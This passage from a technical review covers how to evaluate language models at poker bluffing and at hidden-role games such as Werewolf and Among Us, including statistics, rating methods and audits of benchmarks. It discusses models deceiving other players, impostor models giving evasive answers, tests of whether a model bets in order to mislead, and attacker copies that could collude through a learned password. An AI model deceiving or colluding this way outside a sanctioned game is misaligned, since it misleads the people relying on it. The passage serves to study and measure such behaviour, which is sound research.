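To fix the factual errors, Lin and colleagues built ToolPoker, which lets the model consult a solver before acting. A single request returns the solver's action, the chance of winning and the hands the opponent may hold. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of such requests, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the solver's action, using the required format and making successful requests. The trained model lost only 3 chips to the near-equilibrium program in Leduc, and the judge gave its reasoning nearly full marks. This shows that a model can learn to use a solver,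 but it doesn't show that the model can work out when to bluff, because the solver recommends the bluffs.

### One score and several skills

A single accuracy figure can also hide very different habits. Sattiraju, in *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, a Stanford course project, gave the 11,000 POKERBENCH questions to seven models and analysed the answers with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. Its basic formula is

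P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the question, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula assumes that one ability explains all the answers.

When Sattiraju let the software search for additional abilities, it found none that improved its predictions. Predictions improved when he instead grouped the questions in advance and estimated each model's ability separately for each group. The table converts his results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each method assigned to held-out answers.

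| Method | Typical probability of the actual outcome |
|---|---|
| One ability | 41% |
| Separate abilities before and after the flop | 45% |
| Coin flip | 50% |
| Each model's overall accuracy | 51% |
| Separate abilities by correct action | 55% |
| Separate abilities by action and type of decision | 58% |

Sattiraju measures the improvement against the one-ability method's 41%, but that method did worse than a coin flip, probably because it fitted too many parameters to too few models. The improvement is real but much smaller when measured against the 51% from using each model's overall accuracy, which is a fairer comparison.

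Part of a poker score reflects habit rather than skill. Qwen2.5-7B's score on questions where calling was correct was the highest that any of the seven models got on any type of question. But it scored lowest of the seven on every other action, because it called almost indiscriminately. Similarly, a model that bet every hand would get every bluffing question right, so an evaluator has to check how often a model bets when it should not, as well as how often it bluffs when it should.

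Skill at poker also doesn't reliably carry over to other games of hidden information. In Game Arena, Gemini 3 Pro lost chips at poker but was among the best at Werewolf, where players with secret roles try to persuade one another.

### Charts, misread cards and prompts

A model may play well before the flop because it remembers published strategy charts. These charts cover common stack sizes and raises, so an evaluator can test for memorisation by using unusual ones, much like changing the stakes in Kuhn poker. After the flop, there are far too many situations to memorise this way.

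Poker writing seems to teach models vocabulary better than strategy. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen model on posts from a poker forum in a pilot experiment reported in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*. The model learned terms and rules of thumb but did not reliably learn how to play a whole range of hands. They argue that forum posts tend to explain memorable single decisions, while an equilibrium strategy depends on how often a player takes each action across all the hands they could hold.

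Models may also use poker terms fluently because the prompt asks for them. Game Arena requires models to explain their actions using concepts such as pot odds and fold equity. Singla and colleagues tell models to think in ranges, then award points for using words such as "range".

Instructions can also improve the strategy itself. Wang and colleagues asked eight model configurations to state how often they would take each action with a given hand. The average error was 0.211, or about 21 percentage points for a choice between two actions. When the prompt included a rule derived from a solver's play of other hands, the error fell to 0.100. As with PokerSkill's guidance, the lower error measures the model and the rule together. The models also might not have followed their stated probabilities in play.

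Misreading its cards can raise or lower a model's measured bluffing rate. A model that bets a weak hand because it mistakes it for a strong one appears to bluff, while the opposite mistake may make it miss a profitable bet. An evaluator can check for both errors by stating the hand in words in the prompt.

### Measuring bluffing directly

Evaluators can measure bluffing more directly by choosing a set of situations in advance and recording how often the model bets each type of hand. A solver supplies the equilibrium rates and the value of each action. The cost of the model's choices against an equilibrium opponent is then

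cost = Σₐ (equilibrium rate of *a* − model's rate of *a*) × value of *a*

Wang and colleagues use this formula to train their own system. The evaluator should also report how much the model loses against a best response, which includes losses from frequency errors.

Suppose the pot on the river is 10 big blinds and each player has 10 left. The opponent has checked, and the model can check or go all-in. The opponent has a good hand 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. The model has a strong hand 30% of the time, a middling hand 20% of the time, and a weak hand 50% of the time. The strong hand beats both of the opponent's possible hands, the middling hand beats only the poor one, and the weak hand loses to both.

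An opponent who calls risks 10 to win 20, so calling breaks even when a third of the model's bets are bluffs. At equilibrium, the model bets all its strong hands, which are 30% of all hands, so it should bluff with another 15% of all hands, or 30% of its weak hands. The opponent calls half the time, always with a good hand, which gives a bluff an expected value of zero. The evaluator then prompts the model 200 times with each type of hand.

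| Model's hand | Value of checking | Value of betting | Equilibrium betting rate | Model's betting rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 15 | 100% | 100% (98–100%) |
| Middling | 2 | 0 | 0% | 10% (7–15%) |
| Weak | 0 | 0 | 30% | 45% (38–52%) |

The model clearly bluffs too often with weak hands, but this costs nothing against an equilibrium opponent. Against that opponent, it loses only by betting middling hands, which costs 0.2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.04 big blinds each time the situation arises. A best-responding opponent calls every bet, so the extra bluffs cost 0.5 × 0.15 × 10 = 0.75 big blinds. Betting a middling hand then averages −4 big blinds, compared with 2 from checking, which adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.12. The total loss is 0.87 big blinds, plus or minus 0.35.

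If this situation came up once in 50 hands, the model would lose 0.08 bb/100 to an equilibrium opponent and 1.7 bb/100 to a best response. Even with GPT-5.3's low corrected standard deviation, a match would need about 26 million hands to measure the 0.08 bb/100 loss to within ±0.08, while the direct test takes 600 prompts.

In real hold'em, the evaluator would draw many different weak hands instead of repeating one, because a model can use its cards, rather than random numbers, to decide when to bluff. The solver's rate also applies only if the model reaches the river with the same mix of hands as an equilibrium player. If its earlier play left it with twice as many weak hands per strong hand as that player has, bluffing with 30% of them would make half of its bets bluffs instead of a third. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate the model's mix of hands, or at least say that the figures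 are based on the solver's.

The evaluator can also use the weak hands to test whether the model intends to mislead. The evaluator repeats the 200 prompts but adds a rule that the opponent sees the model's cards before deciding whether to call, so a bet with a weak hand can no longer mislead the opponent. If the model's betting rate falls from 45% to nearly zero, its bluffs depended on the opponent not knowing its cards, which is evidence that it was betting to mislead. If the rate stays near 45%, the model is more likely to be copying a familiar pattern, misreading its hand or ignoring the new rule.

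## Carrying the methods over to games played in conversation

In Werewolf, a party game also known as Mafia, players mislead each other by talking rather than by betting as in poker. A few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. Each night the werewolves kill someone, and each day the survivors talk and then vote on whom to exile. The villagers win by exiling every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers. Among Us, a video game with similar hidden roles, also lets the villagers, called the crew, win by finishing tasks.

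Researchers often use games played in conversation to test deception in language models. Most of the corrections that make poker scores precise don't work in these games, because they need probabilities that nobody has for speech.

### What speech takes away

AIVAT computes its correction for an action by averaging a value function over every action the player could have taken. A poker player has only a few options, but *MINDGAMES* (2026), which reports on a competition with 944 submitted agents, defines the actions in its games as all the strings of text a model can produce.

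An evaluator who runs an open model could treat each word as a separate action, since the model gives a probability for every possible next word. This would satisfy the rule that the probabilities be correct given everything that came before. But at every step, the value function would have to estimate how each word in the vocabulary would change the werewolves' chances, such as starting a sentence with "I" rather than "Well". Votes and night kills come from a short list, but an evaluator can't see a commercial model's probabilities for them, just as with bets.

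Averaging over the hands a player could have held fails for a similar reason. The evaluator would need to know the probability that a villager would have said the werewolf's exact words.

Games played in conversation also lack an equilibrium opponent to play against. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that outside two-player zero-sum games, equilibria are hard to compute and there may be several, with no obvious way to choose among them. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right will crash.

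Researchers can solve simplified versions of these games. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) analyses a version of The Traitors, a television game much like Werewolf, that consists only of voting. The loyal players don't know who the traitors are, but they do better by agreeing on a fixed pattern, such as everyone voting for the person on their left, than by voting at random. When votes are random, the traitors can coordinate theirs unnoticed, which a fixed pattern prevents.

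A simplified game can also supply a baseline, like the agent that always folds in poker. Suppose eight players include two werewolves, nobody has special powers, and the group exiles someone at random each day. Working through the possible exiles shows that the villagers have a 23% chance of winning. If a village of language models does no better, its discussions haven't improved its chances.

Even if an equilibrium strategy can be computed, it might be a poor opponent for testing persuasion. An informal post, *hidden role games as a trusted model eval*, argues that if talking helped the village, the werewolves could imitate villagers, and if it helped the werewolves, the village could ignore it and choose at random. Most talk near equilibrium would therefore carry little information. The post acknowledges that this argument is weaker when some villagers have information to share.

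Werewolf has two sides, and one side's win is the other's loss. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a third side, a Jester who wins by being voted out. In negotiation, both parties can gain from a deal, and playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player anything. The scoring rule can hide these shared gains. *MINDGAMES* includes a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players talk, then choose whether to cooperate with each opponent. The top scorer gets +1 and the others get −1, so a player who helps everyone earn more but finishes second still gets −1.

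### Correcting for the role

The game assigns roles at random with known odds, so an evaluator can still correct for luck in role assignment. Suppose a model wins 70% of its games as a villager and 40% as a werewolf, and two of the eight seats are werewolves. Its long-run win rate is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 40% = 62.5%. In 100 games it will be a werewolf 25 times on average, but the actual number varies.

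| Games as a werewolf, out of 100 | Expected raw win rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% |
| 25 | 62.5% |
| 34 | 59.8% |

The number falls in this range more than 95% of the time. Two equally good models at opposite ends of the range would appear to differ by 5.4 percentage points.

The simplest remedy is to give every model each role equally often, or to replay each game with the roles swapped and the models' memories cleared. If the games are already over, the evaluator can compute the win rate in each role and weight the two by 0.75 and 0.25.

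A control variate also corrects for role, one game at a time. Using win rates from earlier games, the evaluator subtracts 7.5 points from each result as a villager, the easier role, and adds 22.5 to each result as a werewolf. With villagers making up 75% of role assignments and werewolves 25%, the corrections average 0.75 × (−7.5) + 0.25 × 22.5 = 0. As with cards, a wrong estimate adds noise but no bias, provided that the evaluator fixes it in advance and makes the two corrections average zero.

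However, the role accounts for little of the noise in this example. A single game's result has a variance of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234, of which the role contributes 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.017. Removing the role's contribution reduces the number of games needed by only 7%, whereas AIVAT typically reduced the number of poker hands needed by a factor of 54 in play against GTO Wizard AI.

The saving is larger in games that favor one side. One *MINDGAMES* team reported a starting win rate of 16% for the village side, against 88% or more for the mafia. With two mafia among six players, a model that won 16% of its village games and 88% of its mafia games would win 40% overall, and its role would account for 48% of the variance in its results. Correcting for the role would nearly halve the number of games needed.

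### Predicting the result from the line-up

Random assignment also determines a player's teammates and opponents. A predictor that uses the whole line-up should remove more noise than one that uses only the role.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, provide such a predictor for Mini-Mafia. This game has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote, so the remaining villager has to decide which of the other two to believe. The mafioso's chance of winning, *p*, follows

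ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

where *m* measures how well the mafioso's model deceives, *d* how well the detective's model passes on what it knows, and *v* how strongly the villager's model responds to the difference. If *v* is 1 and *m* exceeds *d* by 0.5, the mafioso wins 62% of the time.

Costa and Vicente ran 100 games with each of 140 line-ups drawn from ten models. They fitted the formula to four fifths of the line-ups and used it to predict the win rates in the rest. The average squared error was 0.0073, which is 77% lower than the 0.0312 from always guessing 50%. Every line-up had the same model in at least two of the three roles, so the formula remains untested on line-ups of three different models.

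The formula would still make a weak control variate. A single game ends in a win or a loss, so guessing 50% gives a squared error of 0.25. The formula lowers this by 0.0312 − 0.0073 = 0.0239, or about 10%. It predicts win rates well, but most of the luck in a single game comes from what the models happen to say and how they vote, which the evaluator cannot correct for.

Detectives also did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last, and players called Bob did 2.2 points better than players called Diana. These effects add almost no noise, but they would bias a comparison if one model always spoke last. Evaluators should rotate names and speaking order along with roles.

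The same approach works for negotiation when the setup is random. Suppose a seller's cost is always $50 and the game draws the buyer's valuation uniformly between $50 and $150. A simple predictor gives the buyer half the possible gain, which averages $25. If the valuation is $130, the prediction is $40, which is $15 above average, so the evaluator subtracts $15 from the buyer's result and a gain of $45 becomes a corrected score of $30. The evaluator should also report the two parties' combined gain, because a negotiator can raise its own average by insisting on a large share, even if it loses some deals that would have helped both.

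### Game Arena's Werewolf ratings

Game Arena's Werewolf benchmark has eight models and 31,472 games. Each game has two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a seer and a doctor. Each night, the seer learns one player's role and the doctor can protect one player.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first adjusted the rules to make the sides more even. They had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games under each set of rules. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of the time. The seer could announce itself at once and have the doctor protect it every night. Under the final rules, the doctor can't protect itself or protect anyone two nights running, and a tied vote removes nobody. The village's win rate fell to 56.7%.

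Most of the drop came in a step that changed the tie rule and the speaking order. The last step, which included the ban on repeated protection, lowered the win rate from 60.6% to 56.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The balance also depends on who plays. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), which uses a different version of Werewolf, the werewolves won far more often whichever model or prompting method the players used.

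The leaderboard ranks models by an *equilibrium rating*, which Liu and colleagues developed to compare chatbots on users' prompts. The rating treats the evaluation as a game and is calculated in four steps.

1. Calculate each model's win rate in each role.
2. Imagine three players. One picks a role, and the other two each pick a model. A model picker scores its model's win rate in that role minus the other model's. The role picker scores the size of the gap, and so looks for roles that separate the models.
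3. Find a *correlated equilibrium*, which is a way of drawing all three choices together such that no player would gain by departing from the choice drawn for it. There are usually many, so take the one that spreads its probability most widely.
4. Rate each model by its average lead over the model-and-role pairs drawn from that equilibrium.

For example, model A wins 70% of its games as a villager and 40% as a werewolf, while model B wins 60% as a villager and 45% as a werewolf. With only these two models and two roles, the equilibrium draws the following pairs.

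| Opponent drawn | Probability | A's lead (points) | B's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as villager | 30.0% | 0 | −10 |
| A as werewolf | 19.2% | 0 | +5 |
| B as villager | 16.9% | +10 | 0 |
| B as werewolf | 33.9% | −5 | 0 |
| **Rating** | | **0.0** | **−2.0** |

The best models always rate close to zero, because a model picker could gain by switching to a model with a clearly positive rating, and at equilibrium no such gain is possible. The rating also ignores how often each role occurs in the game. If roles were weighted by their number of seats, A's lead over B would be 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 5 = 6.25 points instead of 2.0.

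| Model | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) |

The intervals come from resampling whole games, which is the right choice because teammates win and lose together. They separate the top four models from the bottom four, but they don't separate GPT-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Grok models from each other.

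The percentages are hard to interpret. Before solving for the equilibrium, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replace each gap in win rates with the probability that one model's win rate exceeds the other's, to allow for uncertainty. But the standard deviation they describe is for a single game, so it does not shrink as more games are played. For win rates of 70% and 60%, the probability is 56% whether each model played a hundred games or a hundred thousand. If the published ratings are on this scale, they understate the differences in win rate.

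Entering near-copies of a model could also shift the ratings. Liu and colleagues show that choosing the equilibrium that is most spread out by the usual measure gives extra weight to a model with several copies, and they devised a different measure to prevent this. The Werewolf calculation, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe it, uses the usual measure.

Kelly presents the game as a test of how well a model detects manipulation and how well it deceives, but a combined rating also merges these two abilities, which matter for safety in opposite ways. The results by role are more useful for assessing them separately. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were weak as the seer, who has to share private information without attracting suspicion.

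Reassuringly, the full data contain no circles, whereas Game Arena's poker results very probably do. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 games, they found about two circles per sample, so circles in a small tournament may be only noise.

### Auditing three other benchmarks

Most social-deduction benchmarks are far smaller. The table compares three of them with Game Arena.

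| Benchmark | Games | Roles | Other players | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Arena Werewolf | 31,472 | Rated separately | Eight models, mixed | Resampling of whole games |
| Mini-Mafia | 14,000 | Every model in every role | Ten models in fixed line-ups | Intervals for each ability |
| *MINDGAMES*, Secret Mafia final | 882 | Results also given by role | 55 frozen submissions | TrueSkill's own uncertainty |
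| Among Us, Milkowski and Weninger | 1,100 | Random | Copies of one model | Intervals for regression coefficients |

Broken games were a bigger problem than luck in the *MINDGAMES* final. Half of the games contained at least one invalid action. Team RLGaming's entrant, the top small model, made errors in only four of its 130 games, but another player made an error in 129 of them. Sixty-one of the games ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a full game. The organisers conclude that the ranking mostly rewarded surviving other players' mistakes. They suggest interpreting any leaderboard this way if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failure comes before the halfway point.

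The top two ratings, 27.2 and 23.8, each have an uncertainty of 2.8, so their order could be due to chance even without the errors. Discarding the broken games could bias the results, since models may fail more often in positions they are losing. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* instead estimates how often each model avoids failures in two-player games and how well it does in those that finish properly. Automatic repairs can also hide failures. The prisoner's dilemma at *MINDGAMES* recorded no errors, partly because the software replaced every invalid reply with "cooperate".

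The organisers have frozen four of the better Mafia agents as permanent opponents for future entrants. This gives later models a fixed standard, like GTO Wizard AI in poker, but the old agents may have weaknesses that a newcomer can learn to exploit. The protocol calls for 96 games with balanced seats and roles, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the overall win rate and 17 on the win rate in the 32 games played as mafia.

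Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of Llama 3.2 play 100 games of Among Us for each of 11 combinations of crew and impostors. Because every player was the same model, the results can show how that model behaves in each role, but not which models deceive best. The impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers and rarely told outright lies. They were more evasive under suspicion, but greater evasiveness was not reliably linked to winning.

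The study also concludes that talking more did not help the crew, but the evidence for this is weaker. The regression estimates the effect of discussion while holding the number of ejections fixed. Discussion helps the crew catch impostors mainly by leading to ejections, so holding them fixed removes much of the effect being measured. Poker's corrections avoid this problem because they remove only the luck in random draws of cards or players' actions, where the probabilities are known, and they average zero however well anyone plays.

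Some published conclusions rest on much less data. In Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, each pair of the seven models played ten Werewolf matches. Even an 8–2 result would be compatible with the two models being equally strong. Mittal's Jester won 60% to 70% of games, but Mittal ran only 60 games across three models and two settings. If Mittal divided them evenly, each combination had ten games, and six wins out of ten is compatible with a true win rate from 31% to 83%.

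### Looking inside the game

A Werewolf game takes many model calls and yields one win or loss, so researchers also measure what happens during the game. These measures provide more data, but the data isn't always useful. In Game Arena, the share of votes that matched the group's eventual choice was near 100% for every model, because players learned to vote with the majority. The survival rate of important roles was near 50% for most models, and this measure penalises a player who sacrifices itself to win the game.

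Asking players privately whom they suspect is more informative. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) measures how often a model's top suspect is a werewolf, how much more the model suspects werewolves than villagers, and whether it votes for the player it suspects. Mirakhor (2026) ran more than 8,700 games of Among Us and asked models for their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, to test whether impostors win by deceiving or by other means. An impostor whose statement makes the other players less suspicious of it has deceived them to some degree, whoever wins. The evaluator should keep the questions and answers out of the players' memories, so that asking doesn't change how they play.

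*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) comes closest to duplicate deals. Seven models played games of Werewolf, and 29 other model versions then judged the players in those recorded games. Since all 29 can read the same conversations, none can look better just because it faced clumsier liars. The method can test only lie detection, because a model that reads a finished conversation has no chance to persuade anyone.

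### Clustered errors and paired comparisons

The statistics for such measurements are the same as for ordinary benchmarks. A standard reference, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), covers comparisons of two models on the same questions and clustered standard errors, which allow for observations that come in related groups, such as repeated answers to one question. Clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which means the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

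In conversation games, statements from the same game form a group because they may be correlated. *WOLF* (2025) recorded over 7,200 statements in 100 games of Werewolf, or about 72 per game. If two statements from the same game have a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of an average is 1 + 71 × 0.05 = 4.55 times what it would be for independent statements, and the standard error is 2.1 times as large. *WOLF* correctly accounts for this correlation by averaging within each game and calculating the standard error from the 100 game averages.

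Pairing reduces the number of samples needed to compare two models, but by less in live games than on ordinary benchmarks. On a benchmark, both models answer the same question, so subtracting their scores removes the effect of its difficulty. When two models take the same seat in separate games of Werewolf, the games share only the starting line-up, and the conversations differ from the first sentence. In the example with win rates of 70% and 40%, if the role is the only shared influence on the two models' results, those results have a correlation of 0.07, and pairing reduces the number of games needed by 7%.

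### What poker research adds

Textbook benchmark methods usually assume that the questions and their number are fixed. Poker evaluators have had to account for repeated checks of a running score and for opponents who search for weaknesses. Their solutions to both problems also apply to games played in conversation.

Confidence sequences suit Werewolf better than poker. The exact version requires a limit on how large a score can be, and in no-limit hold'em that limit is hundreds of big blinds. Scoring a Werewolf win as +½ and a loss as −½ makes the bound *B* equal to ½, so the minimum half-width that Li and colleagues derived, 4*B* × ln(2/0.05) / *t*, falls to five percentage points after 148 games. An ordinary interval needs about 384 games for that precision, so the bound is not an obstacle. However, the opponents must stay the same throughout, so the method can't be used on a live ladder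 where the entrants keep changing.

An evaluator can still find a lower bound on a model's weakness without knowing the equilibrium, by filling the village with copies of the model and training an attacker to play both werewolves. Suppose copies of the model win 43% of games as werewolves against this village, and the trained attacker wins 75% of new games. Switching to the attacker's strategy then gains the werewolves 32 percentage points, less the margin of error, so the model's play is at least that far from equilibrium.

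Attacking from the village side requires more care. If copies of one attacker fill all the village seats, they can learn a password in training and expose any player who doesn't know it. They would win nearly every game, but their win rate wouldn't measure how well the model lies. Placing a single attacker among ordinary villagers avoids this, because there are no other copies to share a password with.
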